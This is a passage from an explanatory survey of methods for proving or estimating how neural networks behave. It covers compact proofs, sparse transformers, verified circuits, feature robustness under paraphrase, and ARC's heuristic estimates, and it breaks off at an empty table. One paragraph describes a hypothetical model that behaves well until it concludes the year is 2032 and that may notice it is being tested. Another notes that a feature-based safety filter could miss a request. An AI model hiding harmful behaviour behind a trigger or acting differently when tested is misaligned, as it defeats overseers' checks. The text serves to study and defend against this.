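A network's attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers derived from the weights. Most of the product reflects the size of the numbers on the list. If researchers remove this part from each matrix, the small values that remain look almost random, and Gross and colleagues call them structureless noise. These values have little effect on the network's answers, but this is hard to prove without multiplying the matrices in full.

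A proof must allow for the worst case. Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1 in size. But unless the proof rules out all the errors having the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 100. In general, n random errors of size e add up to roughly e√n, but the worst case is en.

When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices separately, their upper bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices together, which takes little work for such a small network. But larger networks have ReLUs or similar functions between the matrices. Gross told Filan that accounting for all the ways these can interact becomes about as much work as running the network on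 every input.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation a person could understand of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a large network could be very accurate with no compact proof of its accuracy.

### Other tasks and a larger network

The networks in the first experiment had no ReLU neurons, so the team planned to study modular addition networks that do. Chun Hei Yip, a member of the team, and colleagues took this up in 2024. Wu and colleagues then applied the method to group operations, which are rules for combining things such as shuffles. For example, doing one shuffle of five cards and then another has the same result as some single shuffle, which the network has to identify. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu's more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length,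 which agrees with the earlier finding about faithful understanding.

People had to devise these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which Gross worked on with a different group, explores how to automate the process. The researchers studied a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They trained a crosscoder, which uses one set of features to reconstruct the model's activations at many layers. The proof would calculate how well the model would perform if the crosscoder were exact, then limit how far the real model could differ from it. At layer l, this limit is

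εₗ = Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where εₗ₋₁ is the limit from the previous layer, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference, and δₗ is a limit on the new error at that layer. If each of ten layers could double a difference, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10. The calculation has to allow for this growth even if it never happens.

The resulting bounds for the whole model were vacuous, meaning they guaranteed nothing. They were informative only for a single layer of neurons. Much of the problem was that several features affect the same neuron. If one contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but applying ReLU to each feature separately gives 3 + 0 = 3. The proof treats the strongest feature at each neuron as the only one that matters, but that feature supplied just 30% of the total contribution on average. Penalising the other contributions while training the crosscoder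 raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The researchers regard this way of measuring interactions as their main result.

### Whether proofs can work for large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the original experiment, considers proofs unworkable for large networks. It is instead developing heuristic explanations, estimates made by assuming that a network has no more structure than people have found so far. These estimates therefore use the typical size of the noise rather than the worst case.

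Gross is less pessimistic, and told Filan that he had not yet met anything that seemed like "a fundamental total obstacle" to larger proofs, though several problems must be solved first. Researchers might train a network further to suppress noise that does nothing. This wouldn't remove noise from parts of the network that are useful on other inputs, so for that noise Gross suggests replacing random arrangements of features with systematic ones. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so features stored along them interfere very little. But confirming this for a million features would mean comparing about 500 billion pairs. If the directions followed a regular pattern, a short argument might cover every pair.

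Gross began by trying to prove things about networks, but came to see proofs mainly as a way to measure explanations. An AI system that labels another model's neurons might produce labels that sound right but aren't. If it had to turn its explanation into a proof, people could judge the explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also describes compact proofs as a method of evaluating explanations that come from elsewhere. Even a failed proof can be useful, because the largest errors show researchers where their explanation is incomplete.

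Gross's answers don't refute ARC's judgement. The lack of a known fundamental obstacle is only weak evidence that a practical method exists. The later attempt with a crosscoder still gave vacuous bounds for a model with only 33 million parameters. His remedies for noise would also change the network, so the proofs would not apply to models already in use.

### Training networks to be readable

If a network has to change anyway, developers could train it to be readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, their program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer weights during training as the steps went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages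 the network from spreading one concept across many neurons.

They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. For each task, they used pruning to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it while the rest of the network was held at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

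The researchers then picked three of the circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. The quotation mark circuit has only nine connections, and a person can follow every step. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the matching closing mark.

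Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Understanding this method helped the researchers predict two kinds of error on inputs they had not tested. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a simple list look nested, and a very long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look simple. The model made both mistakes, and such inputs also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

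Gao and colleagues did not formally prove anything about their models. They tested circuits by holding the other parts of the model at their average activations, which shows what a circuit can do in typical conditions but not in the worst ones, and they acknowledge that this is an imperfect test of faithfulness. But sparse models might be easier to prove things about, because a weight of exactly zero contributes no noise. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

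The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, far fewer than the largest language models have. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable ordinary ones. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

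The researchers suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They could build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and see whether larger models contain similar circuits. They could also train a sparse model alongside an existing model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in an ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. This shows that the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but not that they use the same method to choose the closing mark.

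## Proving that an explanation matches the network

Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits work in typical conditions, but a circuit can pass such a test and still disagree with the network on an untested input. A verifier can rule this out over a stated range of inputs. The proof shows only that the explanation agrees with the network, not that the network is correct, so people don't have to specify the task. They need only a precise statement of agreement, such as "the circuit's score is always within 2 of the network's score."

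### Computing a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason must hold whatever the remaining inputs are, which is very demanding for a photograph, since the other pixels could turn it into a picture of something else. Researchers therefore often let the remaining inputs move only a distance ε from their actual values. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use this version:

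decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ that equals x on the chosen inputs and is within ε of x on the rest.

An ordinary verifier can check whether a set of fixed inputs guarantees the decision, because this is local robustness with only the other inputs allowed to vary. To find a small set, a program starts with every input fixed and frees them one at a time. Each input stays free if the verifier proves that the decision still holds, and otherwise the program fixes it again.

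Omar's refusal is an example, using the lender's original nine parameters and an ε of 1, which is $10,000. The program first frees his income. With his debt fixed at 6 and his income anywhere from 3 to 5, the highest possible score is −2, so the lender always refuses him. The program then frees his debt as well. An income of 5 and a debt of 5 would give a score of 2 and a loan, so the program fixes the debt again. Omar's debt alone therefore guarantees the refusal for any income from 3 to 5.

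If the program had started with the debt, it would have found that his income alone guarantees the refusal. Both answers are correct, and neither contains an unnecessary input. The answer also depends on ε. If ε let the other input take any value, neither fact alone would guarantee the refusal, because a high income can outweigh a debt of 6 and a low debt can make up for an income of 4. Omar's whole application would then be the only sufficient reason.

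One pass through the inputs is enough, because fixing more inputs never undoes a guarantee. But a picture with 1,024 pixels requires 1,024 proofs, and Katz and colleagues showed that this kind of problem is NP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues save time by doing most of the proofs on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and give the merged network a range of outputs wide enough to contain the original network's output. If the decision holds across the whole range, it also holds for the original network.

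| Network | Fixed inputs | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Proves class 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| Three neurons merged | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| Three neurons merged | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| Two neurons merged | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

When the ranges overlap, as in the third row, the program runs the original network on an input that seems to change the decision. If the decision does change, the program has to keep that pixel fixed. Otherwise the merging caused the overlap, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

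On average, this cut the time per picture by 41% for handwritten digits, 36% for small photographs and 56% for road signs. Each road sign picture still took 2.8 hours, down from 6.5, on a network with only about 273,000 parameters. The table shows the average size of the explanations when the program had to stop at a time limit.

| Pictures | Time limit | Total pixels | Pixels in explanation, original method | Pixels in explanation, with merging |
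|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 100 seconds | 784 | 409 | 204 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 seconds | 1,024 | 449 | 308 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 10,000 seconds | 1,024 | 502 | 231 |

Faster methods look for sufficient reasons by sampling instead of proof. Bassan and colleagues tested two of them, Anchors and SIS, and at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient on any of the three sets of pictures. On the photographs, 3% of Anchors' explanations and none of SIS's were sufficient. But Anchors took about a second or less per picture, and it is designed to find explanations that are sufficient with high probability, not in every case.

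The proved explanations have their own weakness, because a set of 231 pixels explains little by itself. The pixels might cover the red border of a road sign, but a person has to make that interpretation, and the proof doesn't confirm it.

### Running a circuit beside its network

A sufficient reason identifies the inputs that settle a decision, but not the steps from those inputs to the decision. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply the same idea to circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They keep some parts of a network, set the others to fixed values such as zero, and prove that the remaining parts still behave like the whole network.

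To do this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input z, and the verifier bounds the difference between their scores for the correct class:

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of a sample picture.

The shared input lets the verifier use the fact that both scores depend on the same pixels. Bounding each score separately would lose that information, as interval arithmetic did with the two-neuron network.

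The search tries removing one part at a time, as with Omar's income and debt, and keeps each removal the verifier approves. The parts were neurons for the digits and filters for the other tasks. A filter is a small set of weights that a network applies at every position in a picture. Hadad and colleagues compared this search with an otherwise identical one that only ran the circuit and the network on the sample pictures. They then used a verifier to check whether the circuits from the second search also stayed within δ for all the slightly altered pictures.

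| Task | Parts in network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that passed | Parts in proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Road signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering on a runway | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits passed because the search rejected any removal that would have made them fail. They needed only a few more parts than the sampled circuits, which is more informative. But the test was hard for the sampled circuits, because the search had compared each of them with the network on just three pictures. The outcome also depends on what counts as agreement. When Hadad and colleagues required the digit circuits to keep the right answer ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, instead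 of staying within 2 points of the network's score, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

A stronger guarantee can also make a circuit useless for explaining which neurons matter, because the circuit may include nearly all of them. When the allowed changes to the digits were five times as large, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

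Setting the other parts to zero is questionable, because they may never all be zero when the network runs normally. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove a second property, in which the parts outside the circuit can take any values they would take across a range of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their averages had this property, depending on the task. Gao and colleagues also set parts to their averages, though in a very different kind of model, so their circuits might have a similar problem. Circuits proved to have the property were about as large as the others, but on the photographs they contained 66 of the 72 filters.

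### Four meanings of "smallest"

Researchers usually want the smallest faithful circuit, since a smaller one is easier to read. Hadad and colleagues show with a toy network that "smallest" can mean several things. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six parts using XOR. XOR returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, so anything combined with itself cancels out. The parts compute the following:

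- Part 1 is x₂.
- Parts 2 and 3 are both x₁.
- Parts 4 and 5 are both x₁ XOR x₂.
- Part 6 is x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network's output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also gives x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | All six parts |
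| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without part 1, even though part 6 does nothing. Hadad and colleagues use parts 1 to 5 as their example, but that set is also locally minimal. Testing one removal at a time can mislead. In the circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3, removing either part 2 or part 3 alone breaks the circuit, so both look essential, but removing both leaves part 1, which is faithful by itself.

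Parts 2 and 4 work because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. This circuit shares no parts with the one made up of part 1 alone. Part 1 suggests that the network simply passes on x₂, while parts 2 and 4 suggest that it works out x₂ from x₁ and a comparison of the two inputs. Both circuits are faithful and neither has an unnecessary part, so proving that a circuit is faithful and minimal doesn't single out one explanation.

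Removing one part at a time is guaranteed to reach a subset-minimal circuit only if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network breaks this rule because part 1 is faithful but parts 1 and 2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the rule holds if a circuit must have both of their guarantees.

### How hard it is to find a minimal circuit

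Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with network size. In one basic problem, a program receives a network, a single input and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on that input. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which is also true of verifying a ReLU network.

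Finding the smallest circuit remains hard in this sense even if the network has only a few layers. For many versions of the problem, no fast method always comes close to the smallest circuit, or even succeeds with high probability. Requiring a circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the search harder still, because checking a single candidate then means covering all the inputs.

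Adolfi and colleagues use this difference between one input and all inputs to explain why published circuits sometimes only appear faithful. A circuit that agrees with the network on some known inputs is easier to find than one that agrees on every input, so methods tend to produce the first kind. Their results, like those on verification, are about the worst case, and circuits might be easier to find in trained networks. The results also concern plain networks of weighted sums, although transformers contain blocks of this type.

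Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. A program puts the parts in a line and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the program removes more, and if not, it puts some back. It halves the uncertain stretch each time until it finds a point where the circuit works but removing the next part in line would break it. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 checks. If the circuit only has to match the network on one input, each check only requires running the circuit on that input.

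The person who receives this circuit knows that it is faithful and that one particular part is essential, but not how many of the other parts are superfluous. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, this search was faster than removing parts one by one, but it left larger circuits. Each check required a proof over a range of inputs, so no single check was easy, even though the search needed fewer of them.

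They also found a way to tell how far a circuit is from the smallest possible size. Suppose that removing parts 3 and 7 together from the network leaves a circuit that isn't faithful. If adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain part 3 or part 7. A program can collect many such groups and calculate the fewest parts needed to include at least one from each. No faithful circuit can have fewer parts than that. On the digit network, where the program looked for groups of up to three neurons, some circuits were exactly this size, which proves they were as small as possible.

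### Language models and reworded sentences

Networks with 31 neurons or 72 filters are far smaller than language models. To explain a language model, people use a replacement network whose features stand in for the model's own neurons. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined whether such explanations still hold when the wording changes, and how closely the replacement is guaranteed to match the model.

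The researchers used models from five families, with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and two types of replacement. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of features, and a transcoder imitates a layer's block of neurons. In each test sentence, they picked a word with several meanings and changed the text before it in three ways. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, a medium change replaced all the content words, and a major change had a language model rephrase the sentence.

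They recorded the activations at the chosen word for every rewording and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A program then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those for the original sentence. The overlap between the two lists is the number of features on both divided by the number on either. If two lists of 20 share ten features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the overlap for sparse autoencoders, averaged over each model's layers.

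| Model | Minor change | Medium change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means only about five of the 20 features stayed on the list. Ladner and Althoff tested the transcoders on four of the models and found overlaps of 0.57 to 0.79 for minor changes and 0.31 to 0.54 for major ones.

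The points that the program found need not correspond to any sentence, so these figures are less alarming than they look. In the paper's main example, a request asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and a minor change turns "someone" into "somebody". Inside the box for such changes, the program found a point where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight. A safety filter that relied on those features would miss the request at that point, but this doesn't show that writing "somebody" would get the request past the filter.

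A low overlap isn't proof of a bad explanation either. If the model itself treats the reworded sentence differently, a faithful explanation should change as well. A high overlap can be just as misleading, since a replacement that always showed the same 20 features would score a perfect 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the mismatch between the model and its replacement. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest δ for which a verifier can prove that

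|block(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ for every h in the box,

where the limit applies to each number in the output separately. For an autoencoder, they compare the output with h itself.

In the first layer of GPT-2, the proved limit on the autoencoder's mismatch was below 1, about as much as the model's own activations differed between rewordings. The limit was far higher in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff doubt that features there can be interpreted meaningfully. The largest mismatch they could find inside the boxes also grew, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase.

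They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that penalised the full range of possible errors within a box. This lowered the proved limit by about 90%. It also shortened the explanations from 74 active features to 14 on average, though the autoencoder became slightly worse at rebuilding the activations of the original sentences. The limit was still around 50 for a typical sentence, while the typical box extended only 0.69 from its centre, so the proof allows errors much larger than the differences between the rewordings.

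The same calculation can show which features are sure to stay in the top 20. A feature is safe if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value in the box. After retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features met this condition, though more may stay in the top 20 because the condition is cautious. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low figure to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the prediction stayed the same on the other 79%, and the experiment doesn't separate the model's instability from the replacement's.

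None of this is a proof about a whole model. Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately, using a box drawn around activations they had recorded. A new paraphrase could produce activations outside that box. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they used were about five times too small for that. Larger boxes would make the bounds looser, so Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining the model as well as its replacement.

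### What a faithful explanation leaves unproved

Proving that an explanation is faithful to a network doesn't show that the network's reasons are good. A circuit could perfectly match the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and someone would still have to recognise that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

The proofs also compare outputs, so they can't distinguish the fire alarm's one-neuron network from its two-neuron one. If one were used to replace the other, a proof would certify the match even though the replacement gave a wrong account of how the alarm works. Bounding the mismatch at every layer reduces this problem because the two computations have less room to diverge, but the steps within each layer could still differ.

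A certificate also doesn't verify the names people give to features. It might guarantee that feature 8,753 stays active, but the claim that this feature represents neurophysiology comes from a program's summary of the text that activates it. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that, on automatic tests of such labels, features from language models with random weights score about as well as features from trained models. They also cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features.

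The guarantees depend on the verifier too. Bassan and colleagues, like Ladner and Althoff, used CORA, one of the verifiers that reported false proofs in the 2025 competition. Ladner and Althoff used Lean to check the steps they added, but they assumed that CORA's own method is sound.

A replacement network may lack a feature for something the model represents. Suppose a model represents a request's danger as a small shift in its activations, and the replacement lacks a feature for it. The replacement's output would be wrong only by the size of that shift, which could be well within the proved limit, and a person reading the features would see no sign of danger. Ladner and Althoff suggest that a mismatch that stays large after retraining is a sign of too few features, but a small mismatch doesn't show that none are missing.

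## Estimates in place of proofs

The limits in these proofs were loose because a proof has to allow for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an alternative, the heuristic explanation. This estimates a network's behaviour by assuming the network has no structure beyond what people have found, so the estimate changes if someone finds more.

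### The digits of pi

Of the first million decimal places of pi, 99,959 are 0, which is almost exactly a tenth. Mathematicians expect the share to stay close to a tenth however far anyone counts, but nobody has proved it. A proof would have to exclude every pattern that could make zeros more or less common later, such as one that starts after the trillionth place. It is much easier to assume that there is no such pattern and estimate that a tenth of the digits are 0, as they would be if they behaved like random ones.

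The assumption can also be wrong, so an estimate based on it may need revising in a way that a valid proof never does. Someone who had never seen the decimal expansion of 1/7 would again guess that a tenth of its digits are 0, but would change the guess to none after noticing that the expansion repeats the block 142857.

Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. ARC gives the example of an image network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. Proving how the later neuron behaves would require showing that no other neuron cancels the first one's signal. In practice, researchers assume there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

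ARC tried the approach on the small transformers that find the largest number in a list, where even the cubic proof guaranteed almost five percentage points less than the true accuracy. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor to ARC, wrote an estimate that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors where the proof assumes the worst. According to ARC, the estimated accuracies are much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are. Unlike a guarantee, however, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

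### Surprise accounting

ARC also wanted to measure how much of a network's behaviour a heuristic explanation accounts for. Its method, surprise accounting, uses the standard measure of surprise from information theory. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10. The total for an explanation is

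total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part counts the facts that happened to be true when someone checked. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given those facts.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The circuit has two halves. Each takes all eight inputs and combines them in pairs, using seven AND and OR gates in three layers, until one value is left. A final gate combines the two values. NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE, appear at various points. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

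Without any explanation, each of the 256 outputs could just as easily have been FALSE, so finding that all are TRUE is as surprising as 256 fair coins all landing heads. That is 256 bits of surprise. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

First, the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Given this, each TRUE has a surprise of only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and all 256 together have 106.25 bits. The final gate could have been an AND, so specifying that it is an OR adds 1 bit, for a total of 107.25.

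The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate, so the halves start with opposite values. At the seven later pairs of connections, either both have a NOT gate or neither does. If the choice between AND and OR is random, the correlation between the halves shrinks from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last gate. Both of the last gate's inputs are then FALSE a little less often, and it outputs TRUE with probability

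0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

The remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits, but checking 15 pairs of connections costs 15 bits, so the total hardly changes.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always produces the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, which makes the output TRUE. Checking the seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits and fully explains the result.

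| Structure noticed so far | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof. The two before it are not, because they would fit a circuit that sometimes outputs FALSE.

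The researchers who measured compact proofs had to report a proof's length and the tightness of its bound separately. Surprise accounting measures both in bits, so they can be added. It also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it with everything negated, and joining the halves with an OR. That involved about as much deliberate selection as the explanation's 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By the same standard, a table of memorised facts can fully explain a network that has only memorised facts.

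The measure is harder to apply to a real network because someone has to decide which observations count as surprising, and nobody knows exactly how many bits of selection training has applied. The size of the weights gives only an upper limit on that number.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC now mostly uses a simpler standard, which is whether an estimate is more accurate than one from random sampling with the same amount of computing. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some method can always do at least as well as random sampling by working from the network's structure, though the method may need advice about that structure, such as a record of how the network was trained. ARC calls such methods mechanistic because they deduce the answer from the weights rather than generalising from a sample of outputs.

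In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) support their conjecture with the intuition that choosing carefully what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They admit the conjecture is bold. It implies, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play.

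Random testing is very bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a network does something harmful only when three particular neurons are active together. Each is active on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, so the harm occurs on one input in a billion. A tester would need about a billion runs to expect to see it once. Someone who had found the three neurons could use a few thousand runs to measure how often each is active, then multiply the three rates to estimate how often the harm occurs.

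Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* why such small probabilities matter. A model might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it invented newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise it was being tested. Hilton suggests randomising details such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the possible articles would be convincing. The estimate would then only have to show that some of the possible articles could trigger the harmful behaviour, and developers could train against it without ever finding a convincing article.

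This hasn't worked well on language models so far. Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested small models with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a model would favour a particular token, choosing tokens for which that probability was below one in 100,000. Their computing budget was roughly 100,000 runs of the model. Their best method based on the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for that bias. The method based on internals used only the model's final layer, so the result is only weak evidence about methods that use the whole network.

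### Wide random networks

ARC then turned to untrained networks, specifically ordinary layered ones with random weights. Wu and colleagues' program takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any of them.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it has weights of 3 and 4 on two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over a bell curve centred on 0 is the curve's standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Averaging the neuron's output over 1,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate off by about 0.09.

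The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves (half of this neuron's outputs are 0) and are no longer independent. The program therefore passes cumulants, which are numbers that summarize the activations, from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how much the activations vary and how they vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its sum is close to a bell curve and the higher orders matter less. If each layer has n neurons and the program keeps cumulants up to order K, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

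To reach an average squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the program takes time proportional to n/ε². The program is therefore faster by a factor of n, provided that the depth is fixed, the network is wide enough and the desired error is small. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and tested it experimentally for ReLU.

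In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they kept cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The program often takes longer to run than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of serious effort to optimise it.

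The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the average output was the probability that a certain value exceeded 3. With enough computing for 5,695 samples, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. The program's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that threshold, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the threshold.

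The Alignment Research Center has similar results for some other random problems, such as counting the solutions to a random 3-SAT puzzle, the kind of puzzle used to show that verification is hard. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that the center's methods roughly match or beat sampling on most of these problems, but do worse on one, computing the permanent of a random matrix.

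Deep networks are still difficult, even when they are random. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on the center's program for prizes of at least $100,000. The first full round used networks with 32 hidden layers. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant reports spending most of the effort on an analytic method, then finding that a refined form of sampling did better. This is only one entry, and the second round closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Still, it shows that a mechanistic method has to beat refined sampling as well as plain sampling.

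### From random to trained networks

Random networks do nothing useful, so nobody needs to know whether to trust them. ARC compares its result for these networks to the first step of a proof by induction, which establishes the simplest case. Every network starts with random weights, and the next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes them. ARC expects that step to be much harder.

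The program works on random networks because it can safely ignore most of the higher-order cumulants. Training can make a few of them very important, for example by building a circuit that responds only to a particular combination of activations. The program would then need information about which ones to keep. It also relies on a formula for the distribution of the inputs, and nobody has one for photographs or text.

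Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights become less random.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain trained networks directly, starting with very small ones. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC spent most of its time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time, using the same weights at every step and carrying their activations forward to the next.

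The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and two neurons. Its input is two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC worked out a version that never makes a mistake. At each step, each neuron takes the other neuron's previous activation and subtracts its own. The first neuron then adds the new number, the second subtracts it, and both apply ReLU. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the activations are 3 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. Only the second neuron is active at the end, which means the second number is smaller.

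The trained network works in much the same way, but on some inputs it weighs the two numbers unequally, by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations instead of tens of thousands of test runs. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, mostly from checking that the weights are so nearly equal. ARC considers this a full understanding.

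| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
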